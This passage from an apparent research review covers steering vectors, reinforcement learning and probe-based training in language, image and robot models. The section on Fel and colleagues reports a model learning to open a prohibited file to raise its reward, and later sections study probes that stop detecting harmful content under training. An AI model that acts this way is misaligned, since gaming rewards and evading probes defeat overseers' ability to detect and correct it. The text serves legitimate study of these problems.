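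On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the teacher's gain. In one version, the student wrote the text, learned to match the teacher's token probabilities, and was scored on the training problems. In another, the student learned from text the teacher had written, and the vectors recovered a similar share of the gain on held-out problems, so the improvement did not come just from memorised answers.

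The vectors did much worse with teachers that had not come from reinforcement learning, and some of those runs collapsed. The researchers attribute this to how differently the teacher and student behaved before training. When the two behaved similarly, full training, LoRA and vectors did about equally well. When they differed more, full training did best and vectors did worst, probably because the necessary correction varied more from one input to the next.

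This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the size of the change. The reinforcement-learning teachers were versions of the student, while some of the other training text came from different, larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. A fairer test would use a supervised teacher that had moved as far from the student as the reinforcement-learning teacher had.

### Why a constant works badly near the output

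To find out where a constant shift fails, the researchers also trained one layer at a time. LoRA and full training of the layer worked at every depth they tried. A fixed vector worked in the lower and middle layers but less well near the output, even though the gradients there were about as large as in the early layers.

The likely reason, as with Subramani's GPT-2 vectors, is that few blocks remain after a late layer to turn a constant into different changes at different tokens. Logit lens results fit this explanation. From layer 2 to layer 20 of Qwen3 4B, the vectors' top tokens were unrelated fragments, but from about layer 26 they included "Wait", "But", "perhaps" and "Alternatively". A constant vector promotes these words both after a doubtful step, where they are useful, and in the middle of an equation, where they are harmful.

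The researchers therefore let the strength vary by token:

h + σ(a · h) b

Here b is a fixed direction, a is a second trained vector, and σ turns the dot product a · h into a gate value between 0 and 1. Suppose the ideal correction has strength 4 at one token in ten and 0 everywhere else. The best constant strength is 0.4, which captures only 10% of the correction by the formula for ρ. A gate that opens only at those tokens could capture all of it.

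Using a gate to vary the shift's strength improved the results at all four late layers where the researchers tried it. A control with the same number of parameters but a constant strength didn't improve them, so the benefit came from varying the strength. In late layers the gate values clustered near 0 and 1, like a switch, while in earlier layers they spread over the whole range. Heyman and Vandeputte's steering method also worked better when its strength depended on the token.

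### Avoiding the directions of greatest variation

A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others. For each layer of the base model, the researchers defined the principal subspace as the 10% of directions with the most variation (256 of 2,560 in Qwen3 4B). They then measured the share of a steering vector's energy, or squared length, that lies in this subspace. A vector with a component of length 1 inside the subspace and one of length 9 outside it has 1/(1 + 81), or 1.2%, of its energy in the subspace.

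A random vector would have about 10%, but the vectors trained on four science subjects had only 1% to 2%. When the researchers forced the vectors to stay within the top 30% of directions, the gain did not return, so the low-variance directions seem to be necessary. One possible reason is that the high-variance directions carry much of what distinguishes one prompt from another. In Guda's experiments, disrupting them often made a model treat the prompt as a different task.

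The researchers used the same measurement during ordinary weight training. At each check, they ran the current model and the base model on the same text, subtracted the activations, and calculated the fraction of the squared difference inside the principal subspace. They call this fraction principal-subspace intrusion. It stayed well below 10% in stable runs. In runs that later collapsed, it rose and fluctuated before the score visibly fell, then kept rising as the score dropped.

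To test whether rising intrusion helps cause the collapse or is only another symptom of whatever ruins the run, the researchers removed the principal-subspace part of the gradients once intrusion had stayed high for several checks. Training then remained stable for 2,000 steps. Waiting longer before intervening gave lower scores. Removing the part in a random subspace, or in subspaces of middle or low variance, gave results close to those with no intervention. This is good evidence that updates in the high-variance directions contribute to the collapse, at least for tasks with checkable answers. The researchers did not test training on human preferences or on long, multi-step tasks.

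### Perpendicular vectors with similar effects

The researchers also tested whether other sets of vectors could recover the gain. They trained a first set, then a second whose vectors had to be perpendicular to the first at every layer, and so on, and tested each set by itself. On science questions, the first set brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 67.5% accuracy, and the eighth still reached 62.0%. The decline was smaller in larger models.

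The perpendicular vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained also performed worse than the originals. In both experiments the first vector was best, but the results suggest different answers about how much its direction matters. This may be because Sinii and colleagues changed one layer at a time and trained on a right-or-wrong reward for mathematics, whereas the eight sets acted on 16 layers at once and were trained on a teacher's output on science questions. With 16 layers, a poor direction at one layer may matter less.

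Sinii and colleagues argue that vectors at different layers rely on different mechanisms, partly because perpendicular replacements did worse. The success of the eight sets weakens this argument. Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect on a later readout. For example, if the readout adds the first two numbers of an activation, the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both raise the sum by 1.

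The directions are not arbitrary, however. Vectors distilled from a fully trained teacher resembled those from a LoRA teacher on the same task, and the first vector from one teacher matched the other teacher's first vector better than its later ones. Across physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, the more similar the vectors for two subjects were, the more training on one helped with the other, with an R² of 0.91.

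That figure comes from six pairs of subjects, which are not independent because they share subjects. Even if they were independent, a standard 95% interval for R² would run from about 0.4 to 0.99. The relationship is plausible, but its strength is very uncertain.

### Image and video generators

Image generators are a harder test because a prompt can ask for any words or objects, so the improvement has to vary with the prompt. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* covers eight public models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. A diffusion transformer turns random noise into a picture over many steps, 40 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M). At each step, the network predicts a velocity, which is how the noisy picture should change next.

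The researchers added vectors to the outputs of the frozen base model's blocks, using the same vectors for every prompt and random seed. They trained these vectors, again without a reward, so that the model's velocities would match those of the reinforcement-learning model. In SD3.5-M, text and image tokens get different vectors, as do early and late steps. The network also runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and each run has its own vectors. The vectors contain 288,768 trained numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA they imitate.

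The table gives the share of each model's reward gain that the vectors recovered. PickScore and the HPS scores predict human preferences, OCR measures whether the picture contains the requested text, and GenEval checks the objects and their arrangement. The "averaged" column uses the mean difference between the two models' activations, and the "fitted" column uses the trained vectors.

| Base model | Reward | Averaged (%) | Fitted (%) |
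|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | 61.0 | 90.8 |
| SD3.5-M, without a penalty for moving away from the base model | PickScore | 70.8 | 95.2 |
| SD3.5-M | OCR | 21.5 | 94.4 |
| SD3.5-M | GenEval | 12.2 | 95.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 64.7 | 90.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | 79.0 | 96.3 |
| Wan2.1 (video) | HPSv3 | 59.3 | 111.9 |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Rule-based score | 60.8 | 89.8 |

A share above 100% is possible because the vectors approximate velocities, not rewards, and their errors can happen to raise the reward. The vectors also recovered 97.7% of the gain on 146 GenEval prompts that the base model usually failed.

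In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the vectors in SD3.5-M directly with reinforcement learning, starting from zero. These vectors reached 103.6% of the published model's gain on PickScore and 104.6% on OCR. Twenty-five raters preferred the resulting images to the base model's about 62% to 65% of the time and found them about as good as the published models'. The published models came from different training runs, so the small advantage in reward doesn't show that training vectors is better than training weights.

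Vectors were worse at copying supervised fine-tuning that had taught a model a new subject. The researchers invented six people, used two other image models to make ten pictures of each, and trained a LoRA for FLUX.1-dev on each person's pictures. Fixed vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the resulting gain in facial similarity, while a LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors recovered 81% to 91%. For a cat toy, the vectors reproduced the general appearance but missed the painted face. But on the image models trained with reinforcement learning, a LoRA of the same size had no detectable advantage over vectors.

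Reinforcement learning seems to make changes that are unusually easy to approximate with a constant vector, and the small size of the changes alone doesn't explain this. The researchers replaced the trained LoRA updates with random ones that changed the velocities by a similar amount. Vectors fitted to the random updates removed 33% to 44% of the velocity error, compared with 69% to 87% for the reinforcement-learning updates. A supervised update of the same size would be another useful comparison.

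In the image results, the eight directions of greatest variation in the text stream contain 64% of the vectors' energy for OCR and 54% for PickScore, compared with 1% to 2% in language models. Yet with these directions removed at every block, the vectors kept all of the OCR gain and 79% of the PickScore gain, while the removed part alone produced 8% and −14% of those gains, respectively. In both kinds of model, most of the useful change lies outside the directions of greatest variation, but the image results show that directions containing most of a vector's energy can contribute little to the gain.

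### How the same vector can change each picture differently

A vector that contains no information about the prompt can still help the model write "OPEN" on one sign and "BAKERY" on another if it changes how image tokens use the prompt. In SD3.5-M, image tokens attend to text tokens and to one another. When image tokens were given the unsteered model's text keys and values instead, only 20.5% of the vectors' OCR gain and 10.5% of their PickScore gain remained.

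The paper's attention theorem shows how this could work in a single head. Suppose an image token with query q gives a share m of its attention to the text. Now add the same vector δ to every text key and the same vector u to every text value, leaving the image tokens alone. The new share m′ satisfies

m′ / (1 − m′) = [m / (1 − m)] × exp(q · δ / √d)

where d is the length of a key. The key shift adds the same amount, q · δ / √d, to the attention score of each text token. After the softmax, all the text tokens have therefore gained weight by the same factor relative to the image tokens. Their proportions among themselves don't change.

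Suppose an image token gives 20% of its attention to the text, so the odds of attending to text are 0.25. If the key shift adds 1 to the text tokens' scores, it multiplies the odds by e, giving 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68, and the text's share rises to about 40%. For another image token whose query is perpendicular to δ, the shift adds 0 and the share stays at 20%.

The head's output changes by

(m′ − m)(T − P) + m′u

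where T and P are the average values that the head reads from the text and from the picture. Take a single coordinate in which T is 10, P is 0 and u is 1. The first token's output rises by 0.205 × 10 + 0.405 × 1, or about 2.45. The second token's output rises by only 0.2. The same shift thus has about 12 times as much effect on the first token, and most of that effect consists of content from the prompt.

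The theorem assumes that all text keys shift equally. In SD3.5-M, normalisation generally makes the shifts differ between tokens, so the formula shows only one way a constant could have different effects.

In the refusal experiments on language models, freezing the attention patterns had little effect. Every token received the same vector, and a constant added to all the keys cancels in the softmax. In SD3.5-M, text and image tokens receive different vectors, so attention can shift from one group to the other. Even without this difference, the two results may not conflict, because the image experiment replaced keys and values together. Its gain could depend mostly on the content that attention copies, as the refusal effect did.

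Results from the video model Wan2.1 support this caution. Its image tokens read the prompt through cross-attention, which covers only text tokens, so a shift common to all the text keys should cancel out. As expected, adding a constant only to the input of the keys recovered none of the gain, while the full set of vectors recovered more than all of it. A constant can therefore improve a generator without acting through the text keys.

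### Turning a weight update into a vector

Some researchers calculate steering vectors directly from a weight change. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, start with a gated MLP, which computes hidden values m and multiplies them by a matrix W_d. For small changes, training its weights alters the output by

W_d Δm + ΔW_d m

A vector added before the MLP can produce the first term by changing m, but it has no equivalent of the second term. A vector added after the MLP can supply the average of both terms, and one added after the whole block also covers changes from attention. In the Llama model tested, the MLP's output was only about 40% to 70% as large as the block's.

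Their best-known results come from adapters whose output depends on the activation, so they provide little evidence about constant vectors. With these adapters, accuracy after supervised training was on average within 1 percentage point of full fine-tuning. With one constant vector per layer, the average shortfall was 1.7 to 4.7 points across four models. For Qwen3 4B, the shortfall reached 11.8 points on ListOps, which requires working through long nested lists of operations. Constant vectors can therefore come fairly close to supervised training on many tasks too, so the contrast with reinforcement learning is a matter of degree.

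When Adila and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the adapters also did slightly better than LoRA, scoring about 84% compared with 81.5%. The untrained model scored 10.2%, so much of the improvement may again come from using the expected answer format.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, calculate a constant from a finished LoRA. They imagine turning the LoRA up gradually, with s = 0 for the original model and s = 1 for the full update. The activation at one layer is then approximately

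h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s ∂h/∂s

with the derivative taken at s = 0. Averaging this derivative over many prompts x gives the steering vector. The method makes two kinds of error. If the true change is 2s + 0.5s², the derivative predicts 2 at full strength instead of 2.5, because it ignores the curvature. And if the derivative is 1 on one prompt and 3 on another, the average of 2 is wrong for both. Kunda and colleagues prove bounds on both errors in terms of second derivatives.

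The researchers tested the method on LoRAs for three writing styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. Vectors at a single layer produced the requested style 42.6% of the time on average, or 46.4% when the researchers first merged the LoRAs in a way designed to reduce these errors. The best competing steering method reached 30.3%. The merged LoRAs reached 78% to 80%, but they acted on every layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a constant. Analogies were the hardest style, at about 20% with vectors and 75% with the LoRA weights, which makes sense because a good analogy depends on the question.

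The image results suggest that averaging activation changes can underestimate what a constant shift can do. The averaged vectors recovered only 12% to 79% of the gain, while vectors fitted to the model's output recovered at least 89.8%. For PickScore, the averaged vectors pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short. For OCR, almost all of the benefit came from other directions, since the part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to the average kept 96% of their gain.

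### Why the same gain need not mean the same mechanism

The OCR result is a strong reason not to conclude that reinforcement learning works by adding a constant. The fitted vectors improved the text in pictures mostly through directions absent from the average change that training made. Two fits from different starting points also reached almost the same OCR gain, but the cosine similarity between their vectors was only 0.33, so they can't both be faithful copies of the original change.

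Other evidence does point to a shared mechanism. The PickScore vectors reproduced reinforcement learning's side effect of making images less varied. The reinforcement-learning model kept 55.0% of the base model's colour variation and 51.7% of the variety among images for the same prompt, and the steered model kept 54.2% and 52.2%. Both methods also depend on the text keys and values that image tokens attend to. Replacing these with the base model's left 26.4% of the reinforcement-learning model's OCR gain, close to the 20.5% left for the vectors.

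In a further swap, the OCR-trained model kept 95.2% of its gain when it read text keys and values from a base model steered with the OCR vectors. It kept 44.0% when they came from a model steered for PickScore. The OCR vectors therefore seem to supply much of the same information as training does at that point in the network, though training may produce it in another way. The researchers claim only that a constant shift is sufficient for most of the gain, not that the trained models need one.

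Taking apart the trained weights comes closer to testing what a model relies on. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot-control models, which generate movements by removing noise in a few steps. Small "timestep modules" supply the network with the current step. Their outputs depend only on the step, so at any given step they are the same for every camera image and instruction. The modules are more flexible than a steering vector, though, because they can rescale activations as well as shift them.

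Oh and colleagues kept the reinforcement-learning changes either in these modules alone or in the attention and MLP weights alone. The table gives percentage success rates for three of their experiments.

| Model and test | Before training | Fully trained | Timestep modules only | Attention and MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ManiSkill | 42.2 | 89.1 | 87.5 | 49.4 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO | 54.4 | 90.3 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
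| GR00T N1.6, LIBERO-Spatial | 75.6 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 84.6 |

In π0.5, nearly all of the gain depends on the timestep modules. In GR00T N1.5, neither the timestep modules nor the other changes achieve much alone. In GR00T N1.6, either is enough by itself, so someone who tested only the timestep modules would wrongly conclude that the other changes did nothing.

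## Can reinforcement learning target internal representations directly?

In most of the reinforcement learning described so far, the reward depended only on the model's output, and the activations changed as a by-product. Researchers have also used activations directly in training, in two ways. They can compute the reward from activations, for example by penalising an answer when a probe detects dishonesty. Or they can keep an ordinary reward for the outcome and train a second network to decide how to change the activations at each moment.

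### Computing a reward from activations

A probe is a useful source of reward when no program can check the behaviour. For example, checking every claim in a long answer about history takes many web searches.

The probe can read the activations of the model being trained or those of a frozen copy given the same text. A fixed probe always gives a text the same score when it reads the frozen copy, but the score can change after every update when it reads the model being trained.

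The score can also enter training in two ways. If c(y) is the penalty for an answer y, the average penalty changes with the model's weights as

∇E[c(y)] = E[ c(y) ∇ log π(y | x) ] + E[ ∇c(y) ]

The first term is the policy gradient with a penalty in place of the advantage, and it makes answers with a high penalty less likely. Suppose a harmful answer has a penalty of 0.9, a harmless one has 0.1, and the model writes each half the time, so the average penalty is 0.5. If training makes the harmless answer 90% likely, the average falls to 0.18. The second term is a gradient passed back through the probe, and it changes the model's activations for a given answer. This term is zero when the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, and researchers can also leave it out by treating the probe's score as a scalar reward.

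A better probe score can mean that the model behaves differently, or only that its representations have changed so that the probe no longer detects the behaviour. Researchers therefore evaluate the behaviour separately and retest the original probe after training, often alongside a newly trained one.

### Rewarding corrections of false claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to repair factual errors in its own long answers. They trained four probes on the original model's activations, using labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had web search. One probe finds passages that make a checkable claim, and another estimates whether each claim is false. If a claim is probably false, the model receives a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct it.

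The last two probes score retractions and corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings of how readable and relevant the response is. During training, these two probes run on a frozen copy of the original model.

The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors initially, and 13 came from retractions and corrections that resolved an error. The remaining 35 came from inserting these responses into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The system also sampled 32 responses to each suspected error and used the probes to pick the best. With the same error detection and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, the original model produced roughly 31% fewer false claims, so about half of the 58% reduction doesn't depend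 on the training.

The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so the improvement does not seem to come from saying less. On ten standard benchmarks, the largest change was a drop of 2 points on MMLU.

Prasad and colleagues checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. When the probes chose among the 32 responses using the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's, the share of successful corrections and retractions was almost the same. This check used a single training run, but it is good evidence that training had not shifted the representation away from what the probes detect. Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, so the evaluation could miss errors that Gemini makes consistently. The researchers audited some of the labels by hand.

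The main attraction is the lower cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 or so for Gemini with web search.

Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, used the same approach to train a model that writes exercises for other models. A useful exercise is one that the other model (the solver) gets right only some of the time, here one to three times out of eight. Running the solver on every exercise is slow, so a probe on a frozen copy of the exercise-writing model predicts which ones are useful. When checked with real solver runs, the share of useful programming exercises rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

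However, the exercises drifted towards a single topic. Taking the lowest score from several probes reduced this problem and kept most of the gain.

When a frozen copy of the model supplies the activations, the reward depends only on the text, much as with an ordinary reward model. Training favours text that produces certain activations in the original model, but the reward doesn't require the trained model to have those activations itself. This method therefore arguably doesn't target the model's internal representations directly.

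### Discouraging the use of a prohibited file

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared the different designs on a task that gives the model an incentive to cheat. Qwen3.5 9B played Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target and told the model not to open a separate file that contained the exact number. Solving the problem in fewer attempts earned a higher reward, so the model could increase its reward by opening the file ("peeking"). It could also use a permitted shortcut, which was to choose the lowest number in the range, because that was always the target.

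The researchers took a direction associated with prohibited actions and measured how strongly each run activated it at its strongest point. They subtracted a multiple of this measurement from the reward:

r′ = r − λs

Here s is how many standard deviations the run's score was above the average for the same problem, and λ was at most 0.4. Suppose a run that peeks earns a reward of 1 and has s = 2, while an honest run that needs five attempts earns 0.84 and has s = −0.5. At λ = 0.4, the adjusted rewards are 0.2 and 1.04, so the honest run now earns more.

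With the ordinary reward, peeking rose from about 15% of runs to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. The same happened when the penalty used a random direction. With a meaningful direction, peeking nearly disappeared within about ten updates and honest solving reached 96% to 98%, though part of that success may come from the permitted shortcut.

Another control removed every attempt in which the model had peeked before computing the update. This worked in only one of three training runs, perhaps because it stops rewarding peeking but never penalises it. Fel and colleagues did not compare the probe with a direct penalty for opening the file, though a program could easily apply one in this task.

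They then tested the models on 512 chess puzzles without further training. The solution was again in a file that the model was told not to open.

| Training on Countdown | Peeking in chess | Honest solving in chess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reward | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the trained model's own activations | at most 0.4% | 48% to 60% |
| Penalty from a frozen model's activations | at most 0.4% | 71% |

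The untrained model did not peek on 70% of the puzzles and solved 26% of all puzzles honestly, so it solved about 37% of those on which it did not peek. The trained models had a higher success rate when they did not peek, so they had learned more than to avoid the file. Comparing the last two rows does not isolate the effect of freezing, because the frozen model was a separate and larger one, Qwen3.6 35B.

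The original probe became less accurate after training, by an amount that depended on how its score was used. On held-out runs, its accuracy at detecting prohibited actions fell from 98% to 57% when the gradient passed through it, and to between 87% and 90% with the other designs. A new linear probe was 97% to 98% accurate in every case. Peeking nearly disappeared with all the designs, so a model's behaviour can really change even as the probe becomes less reliable.

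### Passing the gradient through the probe

The clearest case of training on the representation itself is Libon and colleagues (2026), *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They used no reward for the text. The model wrote answers, a probe read its activations at each token, and the gradient passed through the probe into a LoRA. The loss for a token was

max(0, 1 + z)

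where z is the probe's score and a positive score indicates harmful content. The loss is zero once z is −1 or lower, so training stops pushing an activation that is clearly on the harmless side. A second loss kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

They applied this to a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed and to Mistral 7B, which had no safety training. When the probe's weights stayed fixed, the probe's scores improved but the models kept giving harmful answers. (The activations that a fixed probe reads can still change, unlike those in a frozen copy of the model.) When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, the answers became much less harmful. A newly trained probe could still detect harmful content about as well as before.

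The resulting models rarely refused. When asked how to make a bomb, one described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The method also made Qwen3 14B more honest on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment and compared it with scalar rewards computed from a difference-in-means direction. Each cell gives the result for Mistral, then for Llama. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the AUROC of the original probe.

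| Method | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.73, 0.72 | 91%, 89% | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Gradient through the probe | 0.21, 0.30 | 91%, 86% | 0.64, 0.52 |
| Scalar reward, model being trained | 0.01, 0.02 | 72%, 73% | 0.84, 0.85 |
| Scalar reward, frozen copy | 0.01, 0.03 | 67%, 81% | 0.84, 0.85 |

The scalar rewards made the models less harmful and kept the original probe more reliable, but the models also refused more safe requests. The methods differed in both the directions they used and the kind of training signal, so the table alone doesn't show that the gradient damaged the probe. Two further tests suggest that it did. The same probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 when the researchers used its score only as a scalar reward. When they added a gradient through a fixed probe to a method that had worked without one, the AUROC fell from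 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. Each setting had only one training run.

A frozen copy did not prevent every problem. After several hundred more updates, the original probe still worked, but the models responded to harmful requests with long moralising passages or strings of refusals. They also answered only 40% and 58% of safe requests. The models had learned to produce text that scored well without being useful, which can happen with any imperfect reward.

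Wehner and Fritz (2025) found much less damage to the probe in an earlier comparison, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They added a fixed probe's gradient to ordinary fine-tuning of the small model Gemma 3 1B, and the probe's AUROC was 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.97 after fine-tuning without the probe. But the share of toxic responses fell only from 38% to 35%. Using probe scores only to choose which of two answers the model should prefer lowered toxicity from 23% to about 14%, and the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98. The researchers describe these results as noisy.

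### Learning which intervention to make

In the second design, a separate learner takes the model's activations as input and determines how to change them, while the model's weights stay frozen. The intervention can vary at each step, unlike the fixed vectors trained by Sinii and colleagues.

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) tried this on two navigation tasks in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. The agent moves through a grid in one task and controls the joints of a simulated four-legged robot in the other. Both tasks require visiting coloured locations in a particular order. The researchers first trained sequence models to predict the next action in recordings of other agents, without giving the models those agents' destinations. A linear probe could still decode the agent's current subgoal from the grid-world model's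 activations.

A subgoal could also be imposed from outside, by applying a matrix U to the residual-stream activation e at a middle layer:

e ← e + Ue

The change therefore depends on e. Kobayashi and colleagues trained one such controller for each subgoal and switched between them by hand in the right order. The models then solved longer tasks with new combinations of subgoals. Controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although the probe could decode the subgoal through the last layer.

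To do without labels and manual switching, they trained another network, the metacontroller, to produce the controllers. At each step it proposes a new code z̃, and a gate β between 0 and 1 mixes this with the previous code:

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}

A decoder turns z_t into the matrix U. The gate β keeps the current controller when it is near 0 and switches to a new one when it is near 1. The metacontroller was trained by predicting the recorded actions, with access to the whole recording, including future steps. Training did not explicitly penalise frequent switching, but the gate still became almost binary and opened when the recorded agent moved on to a new subgoal.

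Reinforcement learning begins only after that. A new policy, which takes only past activations as input, chooses the codes, and the gate determines how long each one lasts. The agent receives one reward, and only if it completes the whole sequence of subgoals.

### Why this shortens the search

The pretrained model completed these tasks about once in a million attempts when it sampled one action at a time, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from.

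Acting through the controllers makes the search far smaller. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, with four possible moves at each. That gives 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of moves. If the same task consists of five subgoals, each chosen from eight, there are only 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences. The frozen model can already reach each location, so the policy only has to find the right sequence of subgoals. It is also easier to work out which of five decisions led to the reward than which of 100.

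In both environments, this "internal RL" reached a high success rate, while every alternative failed to learn within a million episodes. The alternatives included ordinary reinforcement learning on the actions and CompILE, an earlier method that also divides recordings into subtasks. Another alternative, a metacontroller that had to switch at every step, began with a fairly high success rate but did not improve, so better exploration was not enough without longer-lasting decisions.

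Internal RL also required freezing the pretrained model. When the researchers trained the model together with the metacontroller, the gate usually switched once at the start and never again, and internal RL failed. The useful subgoals therefore seem to come from representations the model had already learned by predicting actions.

These tasks suit the method unusually well because the researchers built them from a few reusable subgoals. It is not yet known whether a language model's reasoning divides into similar units, and Kobayashi and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

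### Choosing one feature for each token

*Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) trains a small network to steer the language model Gemma 2 2B. At each token, the network reads the activation at one layer and chooses one direction from a sparse autoencoder, and the method adds that direction to the activation. The network learns from a reward for the final answer. Its choices provide a record of which feature it amplified at each token.

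At first the policy can choose only from a small set of features. Other features become available once they have been active in the text, which discourages the policy from relying on the same few.

Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on MMLU and 1.0 point on school mathematics. The table shows how different ways of choosing the feature scored on two other tests. BBQ measures social bias, here on ambiguous questions, and HarmBench tests responses to harmful requests.

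| Choice of feature | BBQ | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.2 | 41.5 |
| Random | 58.4 | 45.4 |
| Most active | 59.9 | 48.0 |
| Learned | 65.9 | 49.1 |

Learning made a clear difference on BBQ. On HarmBench, simply amplifying the most active feature produced most of the gain. The unsteered HarmBench score had a standard deviation of 9 points across three runs.

Most of the MMLU gain came from answering in the right format. Restricting the unsteered model to the four permitted answer letters raised its accuracy from 51.5% to 55.2%, and the learned policy reached only 55.6%.

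The record of features is also hard to interpret, because it shows which direction the policy added but not why that direction helped. Cho and colleagues conclude that the labels poorly predict what amplifying a feature will do. A feature labelled "emotional relationships" helped with speed calculations, while one labelled "mathematical notation" failed on some arithmetic.

### Using a steering vector only during training

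A steering vector can also be used to train a model's weights and then discarded. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, first tried this in supervised fine-tuning. For each training problem, they took the difference between the model's activations on the reference answer and on its own answer, and shifted the activations in that direction during training. Across three runs, this raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy on school mathematics from 58.8% to 62.8%, with no vector at test time. Training with random vectors instead made the model worse.

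In reinforcement learning, they used a vector to learn from problems where every sampled answer is wrong, which the ordinary policy gradient can't do. The researchers computed a difference-in-means vector from correct and incorrect answers, then measured how far each wrong answer's activations pointed in that direction. The advantage of a wrong answer becomes

A′ = A + 0.1z

where z is this measurement, standardised within the group. If four wrong answers have z values of 1.2, 0.3, −0.4 and −1.1, their advantages change from zero to 0.12, 0.03, −0.04 and −0.11. Training now favours the wrong answers that most resemble correct ones internally, although resembling a correct answer doesn't mean that the reasoning is any better.

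On two sets of mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of three models by 0.3 to 2.7 points. On programming problems, one model improved, one got worse and one did not change. Chen and colleagues suggest that programming needs a different correctness direction.

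## Can a model change its own representations when asked?

When a prompt asks a model to change its own activations, without an added vector or a weight update, the model can comply most easily by writing different text. For example, if a researcher asks for activations that a probe classifies as happy, the model can write a happy sentence, and its activations will change as a result of the words.

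To separate the two routes, let h(p, y) be the average activation over the tokens of a text y that follows a prompt p. Suppose a request changes the prompt from p₀ to p₁ and the text from y₀ to y₁. The total change is then

h(p₁, y₁) − h(p₀, y₀) = [h(p₁, y₁) − h(p₁, y₀)] + [h(p₁, y₀) − h(p₀, y₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of writing different words, and the second is the effect of the request on the same words. Suppose a happiness probe reads 2.0 for a neutral sentence and 2.3 for the same sentence after the request. If the model then writes a cheerful sentence that reads 9.0, the different words account for 6.7 of the 7-point increase. Measuring the other 0.3 requires keeping the sentence fixed.

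### Thinking about aquariums while writing something else

Lindsey, who tested whether Claude models could detect injected vectors, also asked the models to write a given sentence and nothing else. In some prompts, Lindsey told them to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing the sentence, and in others, not to think about the word.

Lindsey computed a concept vector for each word in the same way as in the injection experiments, then measured its cosine similarity with the activation at each token of the sentence. Vectors for words the prompt never mentioned provided a baseline.

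When told to think about a word, every model represented it more strongly than the baseline of unmentioned words, and more strongly than when told not to think about it. But in most models, the word stayed above the baseline even with the "don't think" prompt. The comparison with the baseline therefore can't isolate control, because reading a word such as "aquariums" may itself strengthen the word's representation on later tokens. The difference between the "think" and "don't think" prompts is better evidence of control, since both prompts contain the word.

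That gap doesn't seem to come just from the word "don't". The gap was much smaller or absent between prompts that said "I often think about aquariums" and prompts that said "I don't often think about aquariums". Offering the model a reward if it thought about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction.

The gap appeared in the second half of the network and shrank towards the end. In Claude Opus 4.1, the word's representation had returned to the baseline by the last layer, so it had almost no effect on the output. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still above the baseline at that layer.

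Lindsey suspects that the instruction marks some of the text as worth attending to, using a mechanism that developed for prompts that ask the model to talk about a topic. The instruction would then work by changing the attention pattern, but Lindsey didn't test this.

### How precise is the control?

In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. Their baseline was the same sentence without any instruction about a concept. They also measured the projection onto the concept vector, which is the cosine similarity multiplied by the activation's length.

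How well Gemma 3 27B suppressed a concept it was asked to avoid depends on the measure. In later layers, the cosine similarity stayed above the baseline, but the activations became shorter, so the projection ended up close to the baseline. For example, an activation of length 100 with cosine similarity 0.05 has a projection of 5, and so does one of length 80 with cosine similarity 0.0625. Later layers normalise their input, so cosine similarity is arguably a better guide to what they receive. By that measure, Gemma only partly suppressed the concept.

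Models raised a concept much more easily than they lowered it, and few pushed one clearly below the baseline. At the best layer in Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction raised the projection by 14 times its normal standard deviation across sentences. In GPT-OSS 20B, it raised the projection by only 0.8 standard deviations.

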